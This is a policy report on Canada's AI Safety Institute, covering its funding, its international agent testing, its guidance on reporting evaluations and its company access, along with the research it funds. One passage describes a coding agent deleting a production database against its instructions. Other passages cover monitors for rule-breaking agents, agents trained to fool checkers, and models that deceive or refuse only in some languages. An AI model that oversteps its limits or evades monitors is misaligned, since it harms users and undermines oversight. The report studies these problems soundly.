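The $50 million in AI for All is almost certainly additional. ISED wrote that it would "expand the capabilities" of the institute, which is hard to do with money the institute already has, and BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* counted it among the strategy's new commitments. The strategy does not divide the sum between the office, CIFAR and the NRC, and without a stated period the yearly amount is uncertain too:

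| Commitment | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 2024, CIFAR's share | $27 million | Five years | $5.4 million |
| Budget 2024, ISED office and NRC | $23 million | Five years | $4.6 million |
| AI for All, June 2026 | $50 million | Not given | $10 million over five years, or $16.7 million over three |
| Cyber defence research, December 2026 | $2 million | Not given | Not known |

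After the attack on federal systems, Solomon announced $2 million to develop new defences, understand attacks that use AI, make AI agents more secure and detect threats earlier (Global News, 2026). This is a small sum for four such broad aims, and it is unclear whether it comes out of the $50 million promised in June.

In July 2025, CAISI committed $1 million, through CIFAR, to the British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on getting AI systems to behave as people intend. The project's backers had pledged $29 million in total, BetaKit reported, so Canada's share was about 3%.

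### Testing AI agents with eight partners

CAISI's clearest record as an evaluator comes from its work in the international network of AI safety institutes. Governments announced the network in Seoul in May 2024, with Canada as a founding member. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025, it published the results of its third joint exercise to accompany a meeting that CAISI hosted in Vancouver.

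The exercise was about AI agents, which *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) defines as systems that can plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks. The European Commission explains that agents bring new risks because people oversee them less. An agent may send an email or run a program before anyone notices a mistake, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

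Canada took part in joint tests of AI models with Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led those on cybersecurity. The participants gave several models tasks from existing public test sets. The models included some whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and some whose weights only the developer has.

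Testing an agent takes more work than marking a chatbot's answers. Suppose an agent can read a company's customer files and gets an email from someone pretending to work there and asking for a customer's address. The tester has to build the fake company, its files and its mailbox, let the agent work, and then review what it did. An agent that refuses in the end may already have copied the address somewhere it shouldn't, which a simple pass or fail would miss. It may also behave differently on the next run, or if the tester allows it more steps. Singapore's institute published advice on these problems in 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, testers should build realistic environments, measure how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself, and combine fixed rules, AI graders and human judges.

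Because this kind of testing was so new, the participants focused much more on how to run the tests properly than on how capable or safe the models were. They mainly produced lessons about method, and did not judge whether any particular product was safe to use. The exercise is also not evidence that companies trust CAISI with unreleased models, since a tester can run public tasks on models already on the market.

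Canada may have more to offer on languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an earlier joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Canada contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the network's multilingual tests, according to ISED. A model that refuses to help with a scam in English may agree in a language its developer tested less. Canada has many residents who speak these languages, so even a small institute there can find faults a larger one might overlook.

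The United States, where most developers of frontier models are based, also helped found the network, but it is not listed as a participant in either exercise. The joint tests can improve the methods governments use, but they haven't given Canada access to the American companies.

### A standard for reporting tests

In July 2026, 20 months after its launch, CAISI published its first blog post, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It belongs to a series in which the European Union, France and Singapore also give advice on evaluations. CAISI argues that evaluators should publish as much as they safely can. At a minimum, they should state:

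1. what the test is for and which uses of the model it applies to;
2. what they measured and how;
3. which version of the model they tested, with which settings;
4. how uncertain the results are and where they may not apply;
5. any conflict of interest.

The post illustrates the fourth point with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Another set of similar questions might have been easier or harder, so CAISI gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for this kind of luck, of 74% to 89%. By the usual method, a second model with 87 correct answers would have a range of about 79% to 92%. The two ranges overlap so much that the four-point difference may be due to chance.

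More questions would make the comparison more precise. With 400 questions and the same success rate, the first model's range would shrink to about 79% to 86%. But halving the range takes four times as many questions, which is expensive if each one requires a fake company with its own files and mailbox. A test that can reliably tell two agents apart could use up a noticeable part of CAISI's budget.

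CAISI also says evaluators should not publish questions about making weapons or methods for getting around a model's safeguards. They should also withhold many of their ordinary test questions, because developers may train later models on published ones, which can raise a model's score without making it any better at the task. The institute suggests that impartial third parties, including the network's members, are well placed to hold these secret questions.

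In AI for All, the government promised that CAISI would conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models", and the post provides a good standard for judging them. But in July 2026 the institute's website listed no evaluations of its own, and none appear to have followed. The joint tests and the advice show that CAISI knows how to do this work, but a hospital or bank can't yet use them to decide which model to rely on.

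### What companies have agreed to show it

A senior official told Hemmadi that when the government launched CAISI, it had not decided which risks the institute would test for or whether the institute would ask to see models before release. Eight major developers had already agreed in November 2023 to let the British institute check their products before launch, but it then had trouble getting access. In August 2024 the American institute announced an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Canada doesn't appear to have announced a comparable agreement with any company.

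Testing a model before release matters because the developer can still fix it or hold it back. After release, a tester can only warn people about a model they may already be using, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy.

Canada also has to compete for access to AI companies' models. Leading companies have asked the national AI safety institutes to cooperate so that developers don't have to submit their models to each one. A developer that already works with the British and American institutes has little reason to work with CAISI too, unless CAISI offers something the others don't.

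CAISI might learn about unreleased models from its partners instead. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, the two countries agreed to share testing expertise, exchange staff and use each other's computing resources. Canada also has a memorandum with Australia on exchanging information about risks, tools and evaluations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. But British officials who see an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement may not be free to tell the Canadian government what they found.

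#### Cohere

Cohere has the closest public ties to CAISI of any company. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reported on a memorandum of understanding in June 2025. Cohere said it would work with CAISI to research the practical risks of AI and better security safeguards for models.

In August 2025, Solomon and Joël Lightbound, the minister for government transformation, announced a memorandum with Cohere on building up Canada's AI industry and the government's own AI services (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). The memorandum was non-binding, according to Hemmadi's *Ottawa will look at Cohere’s tools as it seeks to adopt more* (2025). Solomon's spokesperson said it included discussions about "potential future testing or evaluation" of Cohere's tools.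 The context was whether the government, as a buyer, could use them, but a tool can be very useful to public servants and still leak data or help an attacker.

ISED presents the Cohere memorandum as part of CAISI's work with industry on safety research and testing. But the government has not announced any commitment by Cohere to give CAISI its models before release, or by CAISI to publish its findings.

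#### OpenAI

The government's dealings with OpenAI in 2026 were a harder test of voluntary access. In June 2025 OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT user over worrying conversations but did not tell the police. The user got around the ban with a second account and in February 2026 killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March. He then said he would ask CAISI to examine the company's model and advise his office, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

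On 10 April, Solomon said that CAISI had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (CityNews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). On 30 April, he said that the process wasn't finished. According to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*, CAISI was still settling "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get", and the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. No public report seems to have followed.

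Testing ChatGPT would not have answered the main question, which was when OpenAI's staff call the police. Solomon pointed out that OpenAI's software had flagged the user, and that human reviewers then decided not to refer the case to the police. CAISI needed the company's internal rules and case records, which only OpenAI could provide.

Solomon also said that the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate". That's sensible, since a law based on one terrible case could easily be a bad one, but it also lets a company delay regulation by being slow to share information. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this on purpose.

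### No statute and no powers of its own

The government mentions no founding statute for CAISI in the launch announcement, on the institute's website or in ISED's briefing notes for ministers. If there is none, a minister could merge, rename or shrink the institute without asking Parliament to change a law. Parliament votes on the institute's funding, but as part of ISED's much larger budget.

The same documents give CAISI no power to demand a model, internal documents or answers from a developer, or to delay or stop a release. If it found that a model could help someone carry out a serious attack, it could warn the developer, the minister, its foreign partners and the public. Solomon could apply political pressure, as he did after Tumbler Ridge, when he told OpenAI to protect children "or the hammer comes down". But he has no general AI law he could use to carry out such a threat.

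A power to demand information would have helped most in the OpenAI case, and it is much milder than a power to block products. If the law had set a deadline for handing over records, CAISI would not have had to negotiate over what it could see. The government could still protect trade secrets by limiting who reads them and what CAISI publishes. Blocking a release is harder to justify because current test results are often uncertain, and it would require clear rules on how much risk is too much.

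### An evaluator inside an industry department

CAISI's host department wants Canadian AI companies to succeed. BetaKit reported that Solomon's four priorities when he took office were to scale up the industry, drive adoption, make sure Canadians trust the technology and secure AI sovereignty. CAISI's work mainly serves the trust priority, and a damaging test result for a Canadian product could set back the other three. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister who launched CAISI, had also justified it by linking trust to adoption.

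The conflict is sharpest with Cohere. The government put $240 million into the company's computing capacity before it agreed to buy a stake, and BetaKit described the government's new role in the industry as a shift from supporter to stakeholder. A bad safety report from CAISI could now lower the value of the government's shares. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had also registered to lobby ISED and the Prime Minister's Office on several subjects, including providing AI expertise to CAISI. That isn't improper, and testers do need to learn from developers, but it means CAISI might test a company that has offered to help educate it.

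Shortly before the launch, Melika Carroll, Cohere's head of global government affairs, told Hemmadi that CAISI should focus on "real-world risk and applications", and that start-ups would be more likely to take part if the tests dealt with what customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. Cohere's later research agreement with CAISI has much the same focus. This doesn't prove that Cohere shaped CAISI's priorities, because many independent researchers consider those risks urgent. Elissa Strome, who leads the national AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi the same, though she added that CAISI "can't ignore" existential risks.

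Carroll's point about start-ups shows a weakness in voluntary testing that would remain even if CAISI left ISED. Because companies can refuse a test, they have some influence over what the testers look for. A company will readily accept a privacy test that helps it win customers, but it has much less reason to volunteer for a test that might keep its product off the market.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, so that readers can judge possible bias and decide whether they need another test. To follow its own advice, CAISI would have to state in a report on a Cohere model that the federal government is an investor in the company. It could not fully explain what that means while the government keeps the terms of the investment secret.

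There is no public sign that ISED has suppressed or softened any of CAISI's findings, but CAISI has published so few that this is weak evidence of its independence. The CIFAR stream is better protected, since academics largely choose their own questions and build their careers on publishing. However, CIFAR and the three institutes also depend on ISED for money, and a research grant doesn't give academics access to companies' unreleased models.

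### Should CAISI leave ISED?

The best argument for housing CAISI in ISED is speed. The government opened the institute about seven months after announcing its funding, using a department, a research council and a contract partner that already existed. A new agency would probably have needed legislation and might still not exist, since the government's AI bill never passed.

ISED also funds AI companies, signs agreements with them and hears from their lobbyists, and a developer may prefer to show a model to officials it already works with. A minister can summon a chief executive, as Solomon did with Altman, which the head of a small agency might not be able to do. CAISI's findings can also reach the people who write AI policy without passing through another organisation. Britain similarly placed its institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the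 industry and has its own memorandum with Cohere.

The arguments about access are not very convincing, because CAISI seems to have gained little of it. As far as the public knows, the arrangement has led in two years to a research agreement with one Canadian company and unfinished negotiations with an American one. The argument about speed justified the choice made in 2024, but it is weaker now that CAISI exists. With its majority, the government could also now pass a law.

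A separate body could take several forms. Parliament could turn CAISI into an agency with its own head, budget and right to publish. It could give the testing to the proposed Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, although most of that regulator's work would be on other things. Or it could create an officer of Parliament like the Privacy Commissioner, who would have the most independence from the government but be the furthest from policy-making. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would instead have let the minister name an official of his own department as AI and Data Commissioner.

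Carney and Solomon are promoting a separate international body, a "global technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Global News reported that on 3 December Solomon called the need urgent but did not confirm that the board would be set up. The Financial Stability Board cannot compel anyone, so a close copy would not solve CAISI's problem with access either.

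Moving CAISI out of ISED without giving it legal powers could make things worse, because it would lose the minister's influence over companies and still depend on their voluntary cooperation. A power to demand information and a right to publish without the minister's approval would do more for its independence than the move. The government could grant the right to publish now, as a matter of policy. It could also publish CAISI's agreements with companies and ask a partner in the network to repeat CAISI's tests of Cohere's models, so that CAISI isn't their only judge. Singapore or Japan would be a better choice than Britain, whose government has its own agreement with Cohere.

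## What safety research do CIFAR, the NRC and the national institutes carry out?

CIFAR announced 24 safety projects between June 2025 and March 2026, mostly small grants to university professors, and by late 2025 the NRC had begun 13 of its own for the government. Their subjects range from forged court evidence to AI agents that don't follow their instructions. Few seem to have published results. The best-documented is a tool from Toronto that quickly checks whether an AI agent followed its rules, but on real phone calls it approved about a fifth of the violations.

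### How a grant reaches a laboratory

ISED pays CIFAR $27 million under a contribution agreement, and CIFAR runs competitions for part of the money. The government does not pick the winners, but it influences the research subjects because the work has to support priorities that CAISI identifies (CIFAR, 2024). *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) describes a Research Council that guides the programme and has members from CIFAR, the NRC and the three National AI Institutes, plus three places for others.

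The short grants are called Catalyst projects. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) opened the second round on 3 October 2025 and gave applicants six weeks. Each project could have one or two lead researchers with posts at Canadian universities, and the first had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities. Applicants submitted a budget and a project description of up to seven pages. The Research Council and outside experts scored the proposals. The likely benefit to society counted for 35% of the score, originality and significance for 25%, the applicants' record and the project's feasibility for 15% each, and mixing disciplines for 10%.

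A team could get up to $70,000 a year for up to two years. It could spend at most 20% of that on compute, or $14,000 a year. That is enough for surveys and work with small models but allows only limited testing of large ones. The team reports to CIFAR after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing, and presents its findings to the Research Council. The call does not require a public paper or open code.

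It doesn't settle who owns the results either, although researchers may use the grant to create and protect intellectual property. Ownership probably depends on the grant agreement and the university's policy. The route of the last payment is also uncertain. According to the University of Guelph's *CIFAR AI Catalyst Grants*, money from CIFAR's general AI Catalyst programme, which isn't limited to safety, goes to the applicant's AI institute. The institute then makes the yearly payments. But the safety call was open to professors outside the institutes, so CIFAR may pay some universities directly.

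One weakness is that the institutes help guide a programme that funds their own researchers. All ten projects in the first Catalyst round had at least one leader from Mila, Vector or Amii, though that may just reflect where Canada's technical safety researchers work. The outside reviewers in the second round offer some protection, and only three of that round's eight winning teams named anyone from an institute.

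### What CIFAR has funded

| Programme and date announced | Projects | Money for each project |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst, June 2025 | 10 | $100,000 for one year |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | $700,000 over two years |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | 4 | $165,000 for one year, with a possible second |
| Catalyst, March 2026 | 8 | Up to $70,000 a year for up to two years |

The first two rows add up to $2.4 million, the same total that *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) gives for 2025. This total counts money awarded, some of which the Solution Networks will still be spending in 2027. The second Catalyst round added just over $1 million and Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project added $1 million, so by March 2026 CIFAR had committed about $4.4 million to named projects, roughly a sixth of its $27 million. The rest has to cover safety staff at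 the institutes, administration and later rounds.

*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first ten projects, which were mostly technical. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist at the University of Toronto, is designing safeguards for autonomous chemistry laboratories. The safeguards include a recorder like an aircraft's black box, AI agents that oversee safety, and a digital copy of the laboratory for monitoring conditions. At Mila, Gauthier Gidel is automating the search for weaknesses in language models so that developers can fix them. Attackers could also use such a tool, so its effect on safety will depend on both how well it works and what the project publishes.

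The second round of grants focused more on people and institutions. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists a survey experiment by Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto on whether a chatbot persuades voters more over repeated conversations. Earlier studies mostly measured the effect of a single conversation. Other teams are studying Indigenous control over data, simulated empathy in medical chatbots, and how to certify AI for particular professional roles. CIFAR had expected to fund up to six projects but chose eight.

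When the programme began, its directors said it would concentrate on current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). In practice it has left room for both, with at least eight of its 24 projects dealing with alignment or with controlling AI agents. One of these, Yoshua Bengio's, aims to produce a guardrail that monitors agents by working out the hidden reasons behind an AI model's answers.

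### The two longer projects

CIFAR's Solution Networks bring together researchers from several universities to build something people can use. One network deals with fake evidence in court and with court filings in which a chatbot has invented something. Its team, led by Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo, plans a free tool to help judges, lawyers and people without a lawyer spot AI-generated images, videos and documents.

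Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* that Grossman wants a tool that "knows when it's not sure". This matters because most evidence is probably genuine. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 exhibits are fake, and that a detector catches 70% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine exhibits. It would flag 70 fakes and 495 genuine exhibits, so only about 12% of its warnings would be right. A judge who trusted those warnings would exclude much genuine evidence. The network says its system will support human judgment instead of replacing it, which is the right approach if error rates are close to these.

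The public record shows no paper from this network yet. Its page, CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content*, describes the planned tool and lists the team, but no publications.

The other network studies Nigerian Pidgin English, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often mistake it for toxic or offensive language, so websites that rely on these models may censor harmless posts. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University lead the project, and Canada's International Development Research Centre partly funds it. The researchers plan to create the first tests of bias and safety for Pidgin, with help from a network of citizens in Nigeria. Ogbuokiri expects the work to help immigrant and Indigenous communities in Canada who use other varieties of English, but a test for one dialect may not transfer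 to another. This network doesn't seem to have published a paper or a finished test either.

### What the NRC does for the government

Besides deepfakes and AI agents, the NRC's 13 projects cover safe robotic automation and tests for AI models. ISED's briefing for the minister lists these subjects but not the projects' titles, leaders or budgets. CIFAR publishes all three for most of its grants. There may be good reasons for the difference, since Brooks's 2024 article lists cybersecurity and national security among the NRC's priorities. But without more detail, outsiders can't tell which of the 13 projects have finished or what their results were.

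The NRC may also be building the testing capacity that CAISI has lacked. A National Research Council of Canada job notice, *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, advertises a position to "establish and lead" an AI Safety Lab, which CAISI would fund. Its staff would evaluate advanced AI systems and turn the results into tools and advice for policymakers. The notice shows only that the lab is planned, and a mid-career researcher would have to set it up before testing could begin.

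The government's clearest published result is a joint test of AI models in several languages, which Canada carried out with eight partners. Vij and Chua (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, explain that the participants wanted a common way to test safety across languages. The participants also checked whether an AI model can reliably grade another model's answers by comparing its grades with those of human reviewers. AI graders are cheap enough to use on thousands of answers, but they may miss a harmful answer in a language they handle poorly.

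One lesson was that graders may need to give a single answer several labels. For example, a model might refuse to help with a fraud and then explain how to commit it anyway. A grader who can only choose between "refused" and "complied" would have to leave out either the refusal or the explanation.

### A tool that checks whether an agent obeyed its rules

AI agents may have to follow hundreds of rules from their developer, the company that uses them, the law and the user, and they sometimes break these rules. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a firm's production database although its instructions forbade destructive operations. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues built a smaller AI model to check an agent's output against every rule, fast enough to use while the agent is working (*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, 2026).

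The researchers, at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, acknowledge a Catalyst grant from CIFAR. Sheila McIlraith, one of them, leads a first-round project on the risks of AI agents, so this is almost certainly a result of that project. The tool works as follows:

1. People or an AI model rewrite the rules as narrow questions, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?"
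2. The checker reads the conversation and the agent's response once and keeps that reading in memory.
3. It answers each question separately with yes, no or not applicable.

The checker keeps the questions separate, so adding a rule doesn't change the verdict on the others. It also saves time by reading the conversation only once. On a single high-end chip, it answered 1,000 questions about a text of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1.81 seconds. It also reports which rule the agent broke, which an auditor needs to know.

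The team trained the checker on 394,000 examples that AI models had labelled, and then gave it further training for each kind of task. Its main results were:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Invented conversations under three regulations | 88.8% of verdicts correct, against 83.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 |
| Invented conversations that added two regulations it had not trained on | 77.7% correct, against 75.5% for GPT-5.4 |
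| 543 conversations, each with about 14 rules | Score of 0.885, against 0.922 for a larger model alone and 0.946 for both together |
| 50 real calls about insurance benefits | About 20% of violations approved, even by the best version |

The F1 score in the third row runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when a checker catches more of the bad conversations and raises fewer false alarms.

The first comparison slightly favours the checker, because it had been trained on examples under the same three regulations and GPT-5.4 had not. The second is fairer, and in it the checker leads by only 2.2 percentage points on 40 conversations. The team also ran GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting, so it might have done better with more time to reason.

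Combining the two models looks more promising. The small checker picks the three rules the agent most likely broke, and a larger model examines only those. In the third test, the broken rule was among those three in every bad conversation, and the larger model did better with the three rules than with the full list.

The result on the insurance calls matters most for anyone thinking of using the tool, because those conversations were real. The checker was usually confident when it wrongly approved a violation, so sending only its low-confidence cases to a larger model or a person would catch few of these mistakes. The general training on 394,000 examples didn't help on these calls, and a version trained only for the task did at least as well.

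The team also tested the checker only on English text, and not against agents trained to fool it. Human reviewers agreed with the AI-made training labels in 88.4% of the cases they could score, so some of the labels were probably wrong. Pitis and colleagues seem right to conclude that the tool is suited to monitoring and escalating suspicious cases but isn't reliable enough to enforce rules on its own.

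It is hard to say how much credit CAISI can take for this result. A $100,000 Catalyst grant probably paid for only part of the work. The paper also acknowledges money from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), which is the main federal funder of university science, as well as the Communications Security Establishment, the AI Chairs programme, Ontario and Vector's corporate sponsors.

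A list of CAISI's projects would miss some safety research, such as Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith's *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026). Their method tracks rules about the order of events, such as a requirement to get permission before sharing a file. An AI model labels what happens at each step, and a conventional program then checks whether the sequence breaks the rule. This is clearly safety research, but the paper acknowledges support from NSERC, the Communications Security Establishment and the AI Chairs programme, not from a Catalyst grant.

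### How many research chairs work on safety?

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme funds researchers rather than specific projects. Each chair belongs to Mila, Vector or Amii, usually also holds a university post, and trains students.

In May 2026 Solomon announced $24 million for 20 new chairs and 22 renewals, including one for Richard Sutton, a machine learning pioneer at Amii. The average is about $571,000 per chair, or $114,000 a year if the terms last five years, which is slightly more than a first-round Catalyst grant. BetaKit reported a total of 143 chairs after these appointments.

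AI for All describes an increase from 130 to nearly 200 chairs, but the figure of 130 seems to predate the May appointments. Starting from 143, the government would need only 57 more chairs to reach 200.

There is no official count of the chairs who work on safety. A rough count is 17 of the 143 (12%), including every chair whom CIFAR names as a leader or member of one of the 24 projects above. Six are at Vector, six at Amii and five at Mila. At the same share, a programme of 200 chairs would have about 24 working on safety.

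The true share could be higher or lower, because the rule misses some people and counts part-time work on safety the same as full-time work. One person it misses is Victor Zhong, one of two chairs whose work on evaluation methods Brooks describes in *Building safer AI with advanced evaluation methods* (2025). Still, 12% is well above safety's 2% share of the money in AI for All. Adding chairs may therefore help safety research more than the budget labels suggest, even though the announced expansion doesn't appear to reserve any positions for it.

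### What Mila, Vector and Amii each contribute

Mila has the strongest international role. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that grew out of the 2023 summit in Britain. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists five Mila staff in the secretariat, alongside eight from the British AI Security Institute. Mila also has an AI Safety Studio, which studies the risks of companion chatbots and develops safeguards for vulnerable users.

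Vector has done more of the published technical work described so far. Besides the rule checker and the experimental computer worm, it compared the accuracy and reliability of 11 leading AI models. Davidson's review of 2025 calls this a landmark study meant to make sure the models are safe for high-stakes uses. A hospital or bank would want something close to this study from CAISI. But accuracy is only part of safety, because a model that gives doctors more accurate information may also give attackers better instructions.

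Amii started later, and its Trust and Safety team has five people: a leader, two research scientists, an engineer and a postdoctoral fellow. The team builds on Amii's strength in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. It plans to study vulnerabilities in frontier models and test new safeguards. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, who directs the team, described 2025 as a year of building foundations and said new research projects were under way (Lefaivre Škopac (2026), in *Amii Trust & Safety*). Amii chairs have since received two of the four Canadian grants under the Alignment Project.

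The institutes have other duties too. Amii runs the government's AI literacy programme. In September 2026 Mila took on the strategy's work on open-source AI, which includes models that people can usually download, change and use for free. Solomon said the federal money would be "in the tens of millions", BetaKit reported. Even $20 million would be more than four times what CIFAR had committed to named safety projects by March. Mila has the expertise to weigh the benefit of letting outsiders inspect models against the risk of releasing models that nobody can recall, and it will now also have a large programme that depends on open-source AI going ahead.

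### Canada's part in the Alignment Project

In July 2025 Canada promised $1 million to Britain's Alignment Project, and most of it has gone to Canadian researchers. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR announced four Canadian projects under it in February 2026, each with $165,000 for a year, for a total of $660,000. Extending all four for a second year at the same rate would bring the total to $1.32 million, so CIFAR would need additional funding or have to choose among them.

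Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying AI failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 conversations, a tester who tries 10,000 will see no failure about 90% of the time. A service with a million conversations a day would still produce about ten such answers daily. Jiang wants to adapt statistical methods for rare events to estimate these small probabilities. This could be very useful to CAISI, because its advice on reporting uncertainty is otherwise hard to apply when a test finds no failures.

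Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has started to pursue the wrong goal or deceive people. Zhijing Jin at Toronto is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents. Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, wants to generate artificial data from physics, so that researchers know the true pattern and can check whether a model has learned it. None of the four projects seems to have published results yet, which isn't surprising after less than a year.

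The partnership also offers support that Canada's own grants mostly lack. The Government of Canada (2025) said the Alignment Project would provide dedicated compute and grants of up to $1.8 million, about eighteen times a first-round Catalyst grant. According to CIFAR, specialists at the British institute can support the researchers directly. Canada has paid $1 million for access to staff and computers that would be expensive to provide on its own.

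### Have the findings reached policy?

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence, has shaped how Canada spends its research money. CIFAR used an early version as the first roadmap for its programme. In its 2025 Catalyst call, it referred to the final report of January 2025 to define the risks it wanted researchers to study. Bengio led the review and also received one of the first ten grants, which shows how small this community is. The priorities aren't his alone, though, because many other experts and governments contribute to the report. The reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also include companies such as Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic.

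Canada's research contribution to the multilingual tests became part of an evaluation method that several governments now share. Canada and Australia also lead the international network's research on AI-generated content and published an agenda for it in July 2025.

No Canadian law, binding rule or standard appears to have used a finding from CIFAR's 24 projects. The first grants are only 18 months old, and laws take longer than that. Grant recipients also have no obvious way to put a useful result in front of the official drafting a rule. They report to CIFAR and the Research Council, whose announced members come from CIFAR, the NRC and the institutes, but not from ISED, which writes the policy. ISED can get reports from CIFAR under their agreement.

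The researchers tested the rule checker on European rules for AI and personal data, American rules for investment advice and health privacy, and an industry standard for payment cards, but not on any Canadian law. A next experiment could turn the Treasury Board's rules for departments' own use of AI into questions for the checker. This would take little work and would show whether the rules are precise enough to check.

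Jesse Perla and colleagues at the University of British Columbia are studying what AI certificates, such as the mark promised in AI for All, should measure. Their results may come too late to inform the mark's design, because a two-year grant from early 2026 would end in 2028. If the government designs the mark before then, it should at least ask the team for interim results.

Catherine Régis, who directs the CIFAR programme with Nicolas Papernot, was worried in 2025 by governments' shift from safety to adoption. But she thought Canada could use its strength in research as soft power, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. The international report supports her view, though the research's influence is much harder to find within Canada.

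### Start-ups, company credits and independence

The strategy gives the institutes $130 million to turn AI research into businesses, nearly five times CIFAR's $27 million for safety. Part of this work supports founders building start-ups on research ideas. The institutes are also involved in a new Venture Scientist Fund, which aims to raise US$100 million for at least 55 start-ups from the three institutes, BetaKit reported.

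This doesn't have to hurt safety research, since a company could sell a tool like the rule checker and more people would then use it. But investors will prefer tools that customers want to buy over tests that make customers doubt a product. A finding that AI agents can't yet handle insurance calls safely is valuable to the public but hard to turn into a business. Institute staff who help launch a company may also be reluctant to criticise its products, or those of a firm likely to buy it.

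Gifts from AI developers put a different pressure on the institutes. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, committed $10 million to AI research in Canada, largely as credits for using Claude. Mila, Vector and Amii get $1 million each, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. Their combined $3 million is more than the $2.4 million CIFAR awarded to safety projects in 2025, but the sums aren't equivalent because the credits can only be spent on Claude and researchers can use them for work unrelated to safety.

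Anthropic told BetaKit that it would have no control over research directions or findings. This commitment is an important safeguard, and there is no evidence that the company has broken it. The credits can also help safety research directly, because academics often can't afford to test a commercial model thoroughly.

But the promise doesn't cover every kind of influence. Free access to one company's models makes them cheaper to study than a competitor's, so researchers may learn much more about Claude's faults than about other models'. The stated purpose, "beneficial and responsible applications of AI", also favours using the models over looking for ways they fail. A laboratory that depends on the credits may worry about losing them after publishing an embarrassing paper, even if the company has made no threat. The same concern applies, more weakly, to Vector's corporate sponsors and to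 the Alignment Project, whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

Mila, Vector and Amii could address much of this by publishing the terms of the credits, including whether researchers may use them to attack Claude's safeguards and publish what they find. Public money could pay for equal access to rival models, but a second-round Catalyst grant provides $14,000 a year for compute, which isn't enough.

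## What is LawZero building with public money?

LawZero is a Montréal non-profit trying to build Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. It would probably be used first to check AI agents' planned actions and block those likely to cause harm. In September 2026 Canada promised LawZero $150 million and Germany promised €100 million. LawZero has published a design and a mathematical argument that the design is safe, but apparently no test of a working system.

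### From Mila's second floor to two governments

Yoshua Bengio became alarmed in early 2023, when he tried ChatGPT and saw how quickly it had mastered language. He was the lead signatory of an open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but the companies continued. According to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), he began work on a technical alternative in spring 2024. He launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 to reduce dangers ranging from biased algorithms to the loss of human control, as McIntyre reported in *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents* (2025). Mila incubated the organisation, which still works on the second floor of Mila's building.

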